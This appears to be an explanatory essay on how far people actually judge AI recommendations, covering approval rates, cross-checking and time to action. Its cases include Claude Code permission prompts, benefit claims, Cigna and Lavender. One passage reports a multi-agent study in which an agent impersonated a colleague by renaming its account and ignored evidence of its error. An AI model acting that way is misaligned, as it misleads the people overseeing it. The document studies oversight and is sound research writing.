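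The national average also covers very different practices. In *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Niklas writes that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, and they may not have needed an override to do so. During the interview, the clerk had to match the person's account of their main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed answers, each worth a set number of points. A clerk who picked an answer to get a particular profile would have decided the case herself but been recorded as agreeing with the computer.

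### Overriding without thinking

Doctors override drug warnings far more often. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, hospital software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The software predates current AI models, but the studies are useful because reviewers checked patients' records to see whether the overrides made sense.

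In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function, or 78.2%. The researchers examined 289 of these overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. The 40 prescribers who received more than twenty warnings each overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. This would fit a habit of overriding that grows with exposure, although the 40 may have had more patients whose kidneys they were already monitoring.

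Other doctors had good reason to ignore the software. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately chose twenty drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't describe alerts in general. A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time, and a doctor can also consider a warning carefully and be wrong to dismiss it. So whether an override was appropriate doesn't show whether the doctor thought about it.

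The doctors' override rate differs from the Polish clerks' largely because the defaults differ. A doctor sees the alert after choosing the drug. Overriding it lets the order through, whereas accepting it may mean finding another drug or dose. For the clerk, accepting the profile was the quick way to finish. In each job, people mostly did what took least effort, so the clerks overrode about 1% of profiles and the doctors as many as 96% of alerts. Frequent overriding therefore doesn't prove independent judgement.

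### Coding agents and the 97% figure

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and can run commands or change files. Many pause for the user's approval before they act. Approving a command that deletes a file is a final decision because the file may be gone a second later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests many users click through reflexively. The rate alone can't show this, because a user who read every prompt would also approve 97% if three commands in a hundred were objectionable.

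Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything it proposes. But comparing this rate with the rate for permission prompts shows little, because users have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer another approach, for example, which is rarely a reason to refuse a request to read a file.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with a seeded error. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

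If an attentive user would have recognised the danger, most testers can't have been reading closely. But the experiment had no group whose only task was to judge the command, so it doesn't show how many such testers would have recognised the danger. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that some of the 97% is very likely unthinking approval.

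### Less approving, more interrupting

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), followed what users do as they gain experience. People with fewer than fifty sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Counting each stretch of work by the agent as one turn, users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

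Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to step in later, whereas experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every step.

A user who switches on automatic approval has explicitly delegated the decision whether each command may run, much like the officer who adopts a rule for routine renewals. She may still be judging whether the work as a whole is going well. Her interruptions are some evidence that she is, because she can't correct an agent's course without noticing where it is heading.

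Interruptions are weaker evidence of checking than they seem. Someone who no longer approves actions one by one can only stop an action by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if she objected no more often than before. Many interruptions also have little to do with checking. In a sample that Anthropic had Claude classify, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The trends in automatic approval and interruption are also averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt, and those who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

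Survey evidence from developers is mixed. Among the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 76.6% said that they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, a very high approval rate could come from people who readily approve harmless requests and save their attention for risky ones. But 20.6% said that they approve by default and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time, which people may be reluctant to admit. Anthropic's testers also mostly approved the kind of request that most of these practitioners say they check.

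Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, looked for signs that people who grant agents more autonomy compensate with closer review or more safeguards. They asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in different activities, how often they approved different kinds of action without close review, and which safeguards they used. Where autonomy and approval were clearly related, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Autonomy was not clearly related to the use of any safeguard. These results count against the more reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's data, although 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

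The same survey shows why an agreement rate has to refer to one particular decision. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, which is too close to 61% to establish a difference. A developer may judge the code that goes into the product herself but let the agent decide which commands run on her computer, so an average of her approval rates for the two would not accurately describe how she makes either decision.

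### Getting more out of the same records

A department that has only its own database can still improve on counting matches, for example by finding out how often officers would match the system without seeing its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does something similar with experiments in which one group decided alone and another saw the AI's advice. For each case, it estimates acceptance from how much closer the second group's decisions were to the AI's answer than the first group's. If officers who decide alone match the hidden recommendation on 90% of a batch of claims, and officers who see it match on 96%, the recommendation has raised agreement by six of a possible ten percentage points. The paper sets acceptance to zero in cases where everyone in the first group already agreed with the AI. A department should leave such claims out, because a zero would treat the advice as rejected when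 officers simply didn't need it.

With that baseline, the office can sort claims by how often unaided officers disagree with the system. Suppose they disagree on 2% of straightforward claims and 20% of contested ones. An officer who delegates a random half of each type should override the system on about 1% of straightforward claims and 10% of contested ones. An officer who overrides 5% of both may be trying to look independent, perhaps because she has heard that the department counts overrides. The two officers could have similar overall override rates, depending on the mix of claims.

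Periods when the system got worse are especially informative. Suppose appeals reveal that an update in March cut its accuracy from 95% to 85%, and that officers weren't told at the time. If errors are independent, an officer who judges every claim and is right 95% of the time should have gone from 9.5 overrides per hundred claims to 18.5. An officer who delegates half her claims would have gone from 4.75 to 9.25, and one who signs whatever the system recommends would have stayed at zero. This method compares each officer with her own past record, and the size of the rise barely depends on how many mistakes she and the system shared before the update, provided that the system's new mistakes are unrelated to hers. The comparison fails if the mix of claims changed in the same month. It would also be wrong to cause such a drop in accuracy deliberately, because a bad update harms real applicants,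 but the department can check the records after one has happened.

It also helps to check whether overrides were right, as long as someone checks a sample of acceptances too. Suppose the system makes five mistakes in a hundred claims, and an officer corrects one of them and overrides nothing else. All her overrides are right, but she has missed four mistakes. An office that never asked for first answers can't calculate the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues use, but it may still learn from later evidence which recommendations were wrong and how many of those each officer overturned.

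Finally, the department can test how much the effort of disagreeing reduces overrides by no longer asking for a typed justification on a randomly chosen half of claims. If overrides rose from 1% to 4% on that half, then the need to type a few lines, or the thought of a supervisor reading them, had led officers to accept recommendations they would otherwise have changed on about three claims in a hundred. The department would still need to check the files to see whether the extra overrides were right.

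## Does checking the answer show that the person still decides?

A department that finds a very high agreement rate will want to know whether the officer checked the recommendations before signing them. People use the word "check" for activities that differ greatly in what they can reveal and in the record they leave, so opening the file and the medical letters each time does not necessarily show that she decided the claims herself.

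| Check | Problem it could reveal | Typical record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a source that the AI cites | The source doesn't support the answer | A click |
| Searching elsewhere | The AI left out or misstated a fact | A search query, if she uses her work computer |
| Reading the case file | The evidence contradicts the recommendation | A list of the documents she opened |
| Running a test, for instance on software | The output doesn't work | The test and its result |
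| Asking a colleague | Someone else would decide differently | Usually none |
| Asking the AI again | The answer varies between attempts | A second prompt |

The cross-checking rate covers only tests against another source, so asking the same AI again doesn't count. The rate still depends heavily on what counts as a check and which recommendations are included. Suppose the benefits officer receives 100 recommendations, opens the file on 80 of them, and looks at the medical evidence in 40 of those files. Her rate is 80% if opening the file counts as a check, but 40% if she has to look at the medical evidence. If 30 of the recommendations were refusals and she looked at the medical evidence for 27 of them, her rate by the stricter standard is 90% on refusals and 19% on the rest. An auditor who worries about wrongful refusals might be satisfied with her checking, but might not be if they saw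 only the 40% figure.

### Opening the sources of an AI answer

Many AI search tools list links beneath their answers so that readers can check them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants clicked on one or more of the listed sources only 22–28% of the time. This measure can overstate how much people check, because opening one link counts the same as opening all of them. If each answer has four links, someone who opens one link on a quarter of her answers has checked only about 6% of the sources.

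In that experiment, people overrelied less on answers that listed sources, although they seldom opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised credible sources from the links. If so, the name of a respectable website can affect a decision without anyone reading the page. This did no harm in the experiment because the researchers had selected accurate sources, but ordinary users may be shown inaccurate ones. Ordinary users also have their own reasons for asking, so they may open sources more or less often than paid participants.

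In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues made checking much easier. They showed 208 crowdworkers an AI system's verdicts on whether eight claims were true, with the evidence behind each verdict one click away on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. They used the evidence less when the system also explained its verdict in words. However, calling evidence useful doesn't show how much of it people read, so the result can't be compared directly with the 22–28%.

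The pilot sessions showed that the task itself affects how much people check. The researchers first asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers then asked them whether to use its prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Office staff told to "review the recommendation" may therefore read files less than equally conscientious staff told to "decide the claim".

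### How much of the necessary information did the person consult?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have a stricter measure. They identify the information a person needed to verify the answer, then calculate what share of it she consulted. Opening irrelevant documents therefore doesn't raise the score.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used this measure in two experiments. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm went off and a computer aid offered a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The student had to send a repair order, either accepting the diagnosis or choosing another. The readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten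 seconds, so the computer could record every reading the student opened.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings would settle each diagnosis. A simple fault required two readings, and a fault of medium difficulty required three or four. The hardest faults required two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. A student who looked at three of the four necessary readings would score 75%.

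In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. All of them had a long training session the day before. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row.

During this period, the students consulted 93.5% of the necessary information on average, and the figure didn't clearly fall over time. But they did consult a declining share of the wider set of readings that would have been useful for checking a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues interpret this decline as learning, since the students dropped the readings they could do without. A department that only counted the pages its officers opened might mistake such learning for carelessness.

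Students also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students with the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the repair itself, skipped more steps on the hardest faults than the others. They mostly looked at the readings but skipped the adjustments.

A benefits office could copy the method by listing the documents that each type of claim requires. If the system recommends refusal because a medical letter is missing, the officer only needs to check whether the letter is there. If it recommends refusal because the applicant can walk 200 metres, she might need the doctor's letter, the last assessment and the applicant's own statement. The method works less well for claims on which experienced officers disagree about what matters. The students' readings always clearly contradicted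 a wrong diagnosis, whereas a disability file may contain two conflicting letters.

An average score can also hide whether an officer ever finishes a check. An officer who opens three of the four necessary documents on every claim scores 75%, and so does one who opens all four on three-quarters of her claims and none on the rest. The first officer has never finished a check, and if she always skips the same document, she will miss every error that only that document reveals. The share of claims on which the officer opened every necessary document is a better measure.

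### Looking without taking in

After the 18 correct diagnoses, the aid in the first experiment gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard. The obvious explanation would be that the 18 had stopped checking, but 11 of them had looked at every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis and students who rejected it did not clearly differ in how much of the necessary information they had consulted. (They did differ in how long they spent on each reading.)

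Earlier work from the same laboratory was more favourable to the measure. Manzey and colleagues report that in two previous experiments 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that these people had generally failed to verify the aid's diagnoses properly. Only a minority of participants who had checked everything made the mistake. Incomplete checking is therefore a warning sign, but a person who checks everything may still have handed over the decision.

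In the second experiment, the researchers investigated what had gone wrong. Eighty-eight students used the most automated version of the aid, which again gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had looked at and how they related to each other. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't looked at everything they needed. The other five had, but four of these couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

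Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary information. Anyone relying on click logs to identify these students would have missed more than half of them.

Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking directly at. If the four students really hadn't taken in the readings, they had delegated the diagnosis even though their record of checking was perfect. The student who knew about the contradiction may instead have weighed the readings against the aid's good record and sided with the aid, which would be overreliance but not delegation.

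The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from only a handful of people and memory is an imperfect test of attention. Someone who notices that a reading contradicts the diagnosis has a good reason to remember it, so better recall may come from noticing the contradiction and not only from paying closer attention. Still, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked, compared with four of the five who had checked everything and accepted it.

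Half of the 88 students had seen the aid fail once, at the start of their session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen it fail early consulted 97.4% of the necessary information, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Both groups would look diligent in an audit. The five-point gap may matter more than it seems, because one missing reading can hide an error, but the early failure may also have made students pay more attention to the information they opened.

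People who have seen a system fail in one way may not check more carefully for other kinds of error. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 participants were split during training into those who experienced alarms that failed to go off and those who were only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarms better, but they didn't check the diagnostic aid's diagnoses any better or follow fewer wrong ones. A benefits officer who has caught the system miscalculating a payment may likewise start checking its arithmetic but still accept its summaries of medical letters without checking them.

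*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following faulty aids, and that both experts and novices do so. The second experiment is compatible with this if experiencing an aid's failure makes the mistake rarer without eliminating it, since two students still followed the aid after it had already failed.

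### When is a check worth making?

Whether a person checked too little depends on how much they should have checked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point in 2000 against researchers who described operators as "complacent". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even one who divides her attention perfectly will miss some faults. To call her complacent, a researcher must first work out how often she should have looked. Manzey and colleagues took up the idea by defining which readings a complete check of each diagnosis required, but this doesn't establish that a complete check was worth the effort every time.

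A simple rule is that a check pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

An officer whose cross-checking rate falls to zero may be behaving sensibly if an update has made the system more accurate. Suppose a check catches 70% of the system's mistakes, each mistake costs £500, and each check costs £5 of the officer's time. If the system gets 2% of claims wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × £500 = £7 on average, so it is worth making. If an update halves the error rate to 1%, a check saves only £3.50, which is less than it costs.

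The rule helps to decide whether delegation is wise, but not whether it has occurred. An officer who signs without checking because checks cost more than they save has still let the AI's answer settle the claim. Her checking rate of zero would be an accurate sign of delegation, but not of negligence.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop a more detailed version of the rule. In their model, a worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying its output. (They call the first choice delegation even if the worker then verifies the output thoroughly.) When she detects an error, she does the task again herself. The value of verifying, after subtracting its cost, is

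(1 − p) × [(b + l) × w − C] × d − V.

Here p is the chance that the AI is right, and d is the chance that her checking detects an error if there is one. She gains b if she succeeds and loses l if she fails. If she redoes the task, her chance of success is w and the cost is C. The cost of checking is V. If she always succeeds the second time and redoing the task costs nothing, the formula reduces to the simple rule.

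Those two conditions can change whether a check pays. If the officer decides only 80% of the reopened claims correctly and spends £50 of her time on each, catching an error saves £400 − £50 = £350 on average. At an error rate of 2%, the check is worth £4.90, so it no longer covers its £5 cost.

Both versions assume that checking never leads the officer to reject a correct recommendation. If it makes her wrongly overturn one correct recommendation in a hundred, at £500 each, the loss is 0.98 × 0.01 × £500 = £4.90 per claim. That is most of the £7 that the check was worth under the simple rule. Even a small rate of false alarms matters a great deal when the system is accurate, because most of its recommendations are correct and could be wrongly overturned.

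In the model, the value of a check also depends on whose losses are counted. A wrongful refusal may cost the applicant £500 but cause the officer only £50 worth of trouble, so a check worth £7 based on the applicant's loss is worth only 70p to the officer. Huang and colleagues show that a worker can therefore act rationally in her own interest and still check less than the institution would want. Better training in spotting errors wouldn't remove this conflict. The department could reduce it by giving her time for checks or making her share more of the loss from missed errors.

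They also find that when two ways of working are almost equally good for a worker, a slight change in her ability to verify can move her from verifying the AI's output to accepting it unverified, or back to doing the whole task herself. Two officers with nearly the same skill could therefore have very different cross-checking rates. This is a mathematical result about workers who choose what is best for them, and real officers rarely know the probabilities involved. Still, it suggests that a sudden fall in checking need not reflect a sudden change in attitude.

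Checking an answer takes time and attention away from other work. The review by Parasuraman and Manzey finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the losses from how people divided their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. In earlier data analysed with the model, people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the explanation that they had grown complacent. The model also implied that the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule a check is worth more when errors are more frequent. The reliability of an "optimal" rate of checking therefore depends on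 the model used to calculate it.

### Checking the right cases

The overall rate of checking doesn't show whether an officer checks the claims that need it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are contested and 800 are routine. The system gets 6% of the contested claims and 1% of the routine ones wrong, making 12 and 8 errors respectively, or 2% overall. If a check catches 70% of errors and each uncaught error costs £500, checking is worth an average of £21 per contested claim and £3.50 per routine one. If each check costs £5, the officer should check all 200 contested claims and none of the routine ones.

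Her cross-checking rate would then be 20%, and she would catch about eight of the 20 errors. A colleague who checked a random fifth of all claims would have the same rate but catch only about three. An officer who checked half the routine claims and no contested ones would have a rate of 40% and also catch about three. So a department learns more from how an officer's checking varies with the risk of error than from her average rate. If she checks contested claims far more often, she must at least be distinguishing them from routine ones, although she might need only a glance at the claim type to do so.

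The calculation leaves out one benefit of checking routine claims. If nobody checks them, nobody will notice when an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. At 5%, each check would be worth £17.50. An office should therefore check a small random sample of routine claims even when each check costs more than it saves. It could assign that sample to a separate reviewer, in which case the officer's own checking rate would still be zero.

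### Checks that would have agreed anyway

A check can correct the AI only if it might give a different result, and asking the same model again often doesn't meet that condition. If a system is right on 95 claims in a hundred and, when asked again, repeats all 95 correct answers and four of the five wrong ones, then 95 of the 99 repeated answers are correct. A repeated answer is therefore 96% likely to be right, so asking again has raised the officer's justified confidence by only one percentage point. If she instead reads the file, and would notice 70% of the system's errors without raising false alarms, finding nothing wrong should make her about 98.4% confident that the answer is right.

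Asking the AI again is more useful when its answers vary, because a changed answer is a warning. But an officer who keeps going back to the AI may also be relying on it more. If she asks it to explain its recommendation, she may only get a more persuasive version of the same mistake.

Reading a source that the AI chose is only a partly independent check, because it can reveal that the AI misread a letter but not that it ignored another one. Searching for confirmation is weak in a similar way. An officer who looks for people who work with a certain condition will probably find some, whether or not the AI is right that the condition rarely prevents people from working. She would do better to search for what she would expect to find if the recommendation were wrong.

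People who use AI agents may also count the agent's own checks as theirs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The paper also describes a run outside this sample. An agent that had to contact a colleague named Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended, although two observations had shown it evidence of its mistake.

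All 95 runs in the sample had failed, so they can't show how often agents correct themselves. The runs were also annotated by an AI model, Claude, although Wang and colleagues compared some of its annotations with human labels. Still, the figures show that an agent can have contrary evidence in its record and carry on regardless, much as Manzey's students did. A user who approves an agent's work because it reports having checked everything has therefore tested very little herself. She would learn more from choosing a test that would fail if the particular thing she asked for were missing, because the existing tests may only show that nothing else has broken.

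### Checks that leave no record

Some of the best checks never appear in a log. An officer with twenty years' experience may know that a certain diagnosis always qualifies an applicant for the allowance. When the system recommends refusing such a claim, she can see that it is wrong without opening a document or searching for anything. She has judged the case using knowledge that is independent of the AI. That knowledge arguably counts as another source under the definition of the cross-checking rate, but a department that counts clicks will record no check.

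The same goes for asking the colleague at the next desk or consulting a paper file. A department that ranks its officers by recorded checks may therefore put its most experienced officer at the bottom. She could easily raise her score by opening documents she doesn't need, but that would make the log less accurate.

Asking officers how they reached a decision can reveal some of these checks. Warren and colleagues included participants' own knowledge among the sources of information they asked about. They also found that people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the evidence. But an officer who reports that she relied on her experience may only have found the recommendation familiar, and nobody can verify her account from the screen.

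### When the check contradicts the AI

Checks are most informative when they turn up evidence against the AI's answer, because the officer then has to choose between the two. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim because a medical letter is missing. If the officer finds the letter in the file and pays the claim, the recommendation didn't determine her decision. When a check supports the AI's answer, her decision would look the same whether or not she took the result into account.

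A department can observe this by seeding closed claims with errors. Suppose two officers each receive 20 claims in which a document plainly contradicts the recommendation. Officer A opens the contradicting document on 12 claims and overturns the recommendation on 11 of them. Officer B opens it on all 20 but overturns only six. B has the higher cross-checking rate, 100% against 60%, but A overturned the recommendation in about 92% of the cases where she saw the contrary evidence, and B in only 30%.

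A probably delegated the eight claims on which she didn't open the document, unless she relied on knowledge that left no record. She probably judged most of the others. B's record is harder to explain. She may open documents out of habit without reading them, or she may read them but trust the system more than the documents. The question that Manzey and colleagues asked their students would help show which. If B can say right after signing what the letter said and why she followed the recommendation anyway, she has judged the claim, perhaps badly. If she repeatedly can't say what was in it, her checks are no evidence that she decides. The department would have to limit the question to a few claims, because an officer who expects it will read more carefully.

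Ordinary claims provide this kind of evidence slowly. If 2% of answers are wrong and checking catches 70% of those errors, an officer who checks fifteen claims a day will find about one real contradiction a week. Her log won't show it unless someone later reviews the file and finds the document that should have changed her mind.

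## What does the time between answer and action show?

The log that records which documents an officer opened usually also records when she signed. A department can therefore calculate her time to action on every claim, and very short times look like proof that she reviewed nothing. Journalists have used such times as evidence of nominal review in two well-known cases, one about health insurance and the other about war.

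### 1.2 seconds and 20 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses software called PXDX, which checks each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software flags the claim and a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reports that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

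That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches, so the average of 1.2 seconds doesn't mean that a doctor spent that long looking at each claim in turn. One former Cigna doctor said that fifty denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, whereas fifty would take a minute at the average rate. The average covers only denials, and it's unclear how many claims the system approved.

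Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give further details. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect payment, not care. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the list, acknowledged that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said the list simply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. On his account, Cigna exercised its judgement when it wrote the list. This resembles the benefits officer's rule for routine renewals, except that the doctors who signed the denials hadn't necessarily helped make the rule.

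The other figure concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to the outlet's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said they would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The figure is therefore one person's estimate of their own habit, not a measured average. Common Dreams quotes a source identified as B., who said that a human had to verify the target for "just a few seconds". Fortune (2024) notes that the sources are anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

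The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied to the Guardian that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described the reported system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF gave no figure for the time spent on each target. It also described what the rules require, whereas the anonymous source described what officers did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

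If the source's account is accurate, 20 seconds may have been enough for the check that officers made, which was to confirm that the target was a man. That check can't show whether he was a militant, and spending longer on it wouldn't have helped. But if analysts had already examined the evidence independently, a final 20-second confirmation could have followed a real judgement. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know what people did during the interval and before it.

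### Starting and stopping the clock

Time to action starts when the AI's answer becomes available, but many systems display their answers word by word. A 300-word recommendation displayed at ten words a second takes 30 seconds to finish, so an officer who signs eight seconds after the last word signs 38 seconds after the first. Timing from the last word leaves out any time she spent reading as the text appeared, while timing from the first word includes any time she spent waiting for it.

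In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that appeared word by word. The timer started, and people could answer, only once the explanation was complete. For people who saw only the prediction, the timer started as soon as it appeared. This is a sensible way to measure how long people hesitate once they have all the information, but it leaves out the time they spent on the case while the explanation was appearing.

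Idle time causes the opposite problem, because an officer who opens a recommendation and goes to lunch may appear to have considered it for an hour. Marusich and colleagues removed any response that took more than three standard deviations longer than the person's own average, which eliminated 145 of 6,400 responses. That rule doesn't work on short records, because a very long response time also raises the average and the standard deviation. With ten or fewer decisions, no response time can exceed the limit.

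Using the median avoids much of the distortion caused by a few very long times. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice alone, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The final choice took 13.2 seconds on average, but the median was only 5.9 seconds, because a few people who took several minutes raised the average to more than twice the median.

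Batches are harder to correct for. An officer might read twenty files in the morning, note her decisions on paper, then open the recommendations one after another and sign those that match, taking three seconds over each. She made her decisions without the AI, but her times look the same as those of someone who signs whatever appears. If the software instead measures the time between signatures, it records the entire morning for the first file and three seconds for each of the others.

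A department can avoid some of these mistakes by recording when the officer first opened each claim file, when the recommendation appeared on her screen, and when she signed. It should also record whether she signed claims one at a time or several at once.

### What a short time can rule out

An officer who approves a long recommendation within seconds can't have read it all. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult, a 300-word recommendation takes 75 seconds to read. If she approves it eight seconds after the first word appears, she would have to read 2,250 words a minute to finish it. Even someone who reads twice as fast as usual would need more than half a minute, so the exact reading speed doesn't change the conclusion.

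The calculation has to start when the first word appears, because if the text had come in over 75 seconds, she could have read every word as it arrived and signed immediately after the last one.

Even if the calculation is correct, it shows only that she didn't read the full recommendation in that interval. She might have read the file beforehand and needed only the first line, "refuse". To see who was reading the AI's explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87% didn't follow it. They hadn't read the explanation carefully, but all of them had already made a correct first choice without it, which matched the AI's suggestion.

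The time an officer spends on the file is better evidence of whether she delegated the decision than the time she spends on the recommendation. A 2,000-word disability file takes over eight minutes to read. The department can add up how long she had it open, before and after the recommendation appeared. If the total is eight seconds, she could not have read the whole file unless she had a paper copy. She might still have judged the claim from a single decisive document, so the department would have to know what the claim required.

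Workload also limits how long a person can have spent on each decision, including any time spent reading the file beforehand. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Over 40 working days of eight hours, she could have spent an average of at most 9.5 seconds on each claim, even if she did nothing else. That is too little time to read most of the patients' records carefully, however Cigna calculated its average of 1.2 seconds, but it doesn't show that the denials were wrong.

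Long times don't support a similar argument, because an officer who takes four minutes may have read the file carefully, read it without noticing the problem, or answered an email. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly by searching the web. With the standard display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average, and people who accepted one took 252. A soft limit of five minutes may have brought the two averages closer together, but people evidently still missed errors after about four minutes of inspection.

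### What else makes people faster or slower

Spillner and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate separately how several factors affected the time people took to make their final choice. People took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Compared with a suggestion alone, adding an explanation multiplied the time by 1.9 if it highlighted the important data, by 3.2 if it was a bar chart and by 4.0 if it was written.

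These effects are large enough to hide differences between officers. An officer who takes ten seconds to consider an unexplained suggestion that contradicts her would take about 5.4 seconds if it agreed with her. If the suggestion came with a written explanation, she would take about 40 seconds when it contradicted her and 22 when it agreed. A team whose software writes explanations may therefore look four times as conscientious as a team whose software doesn't.

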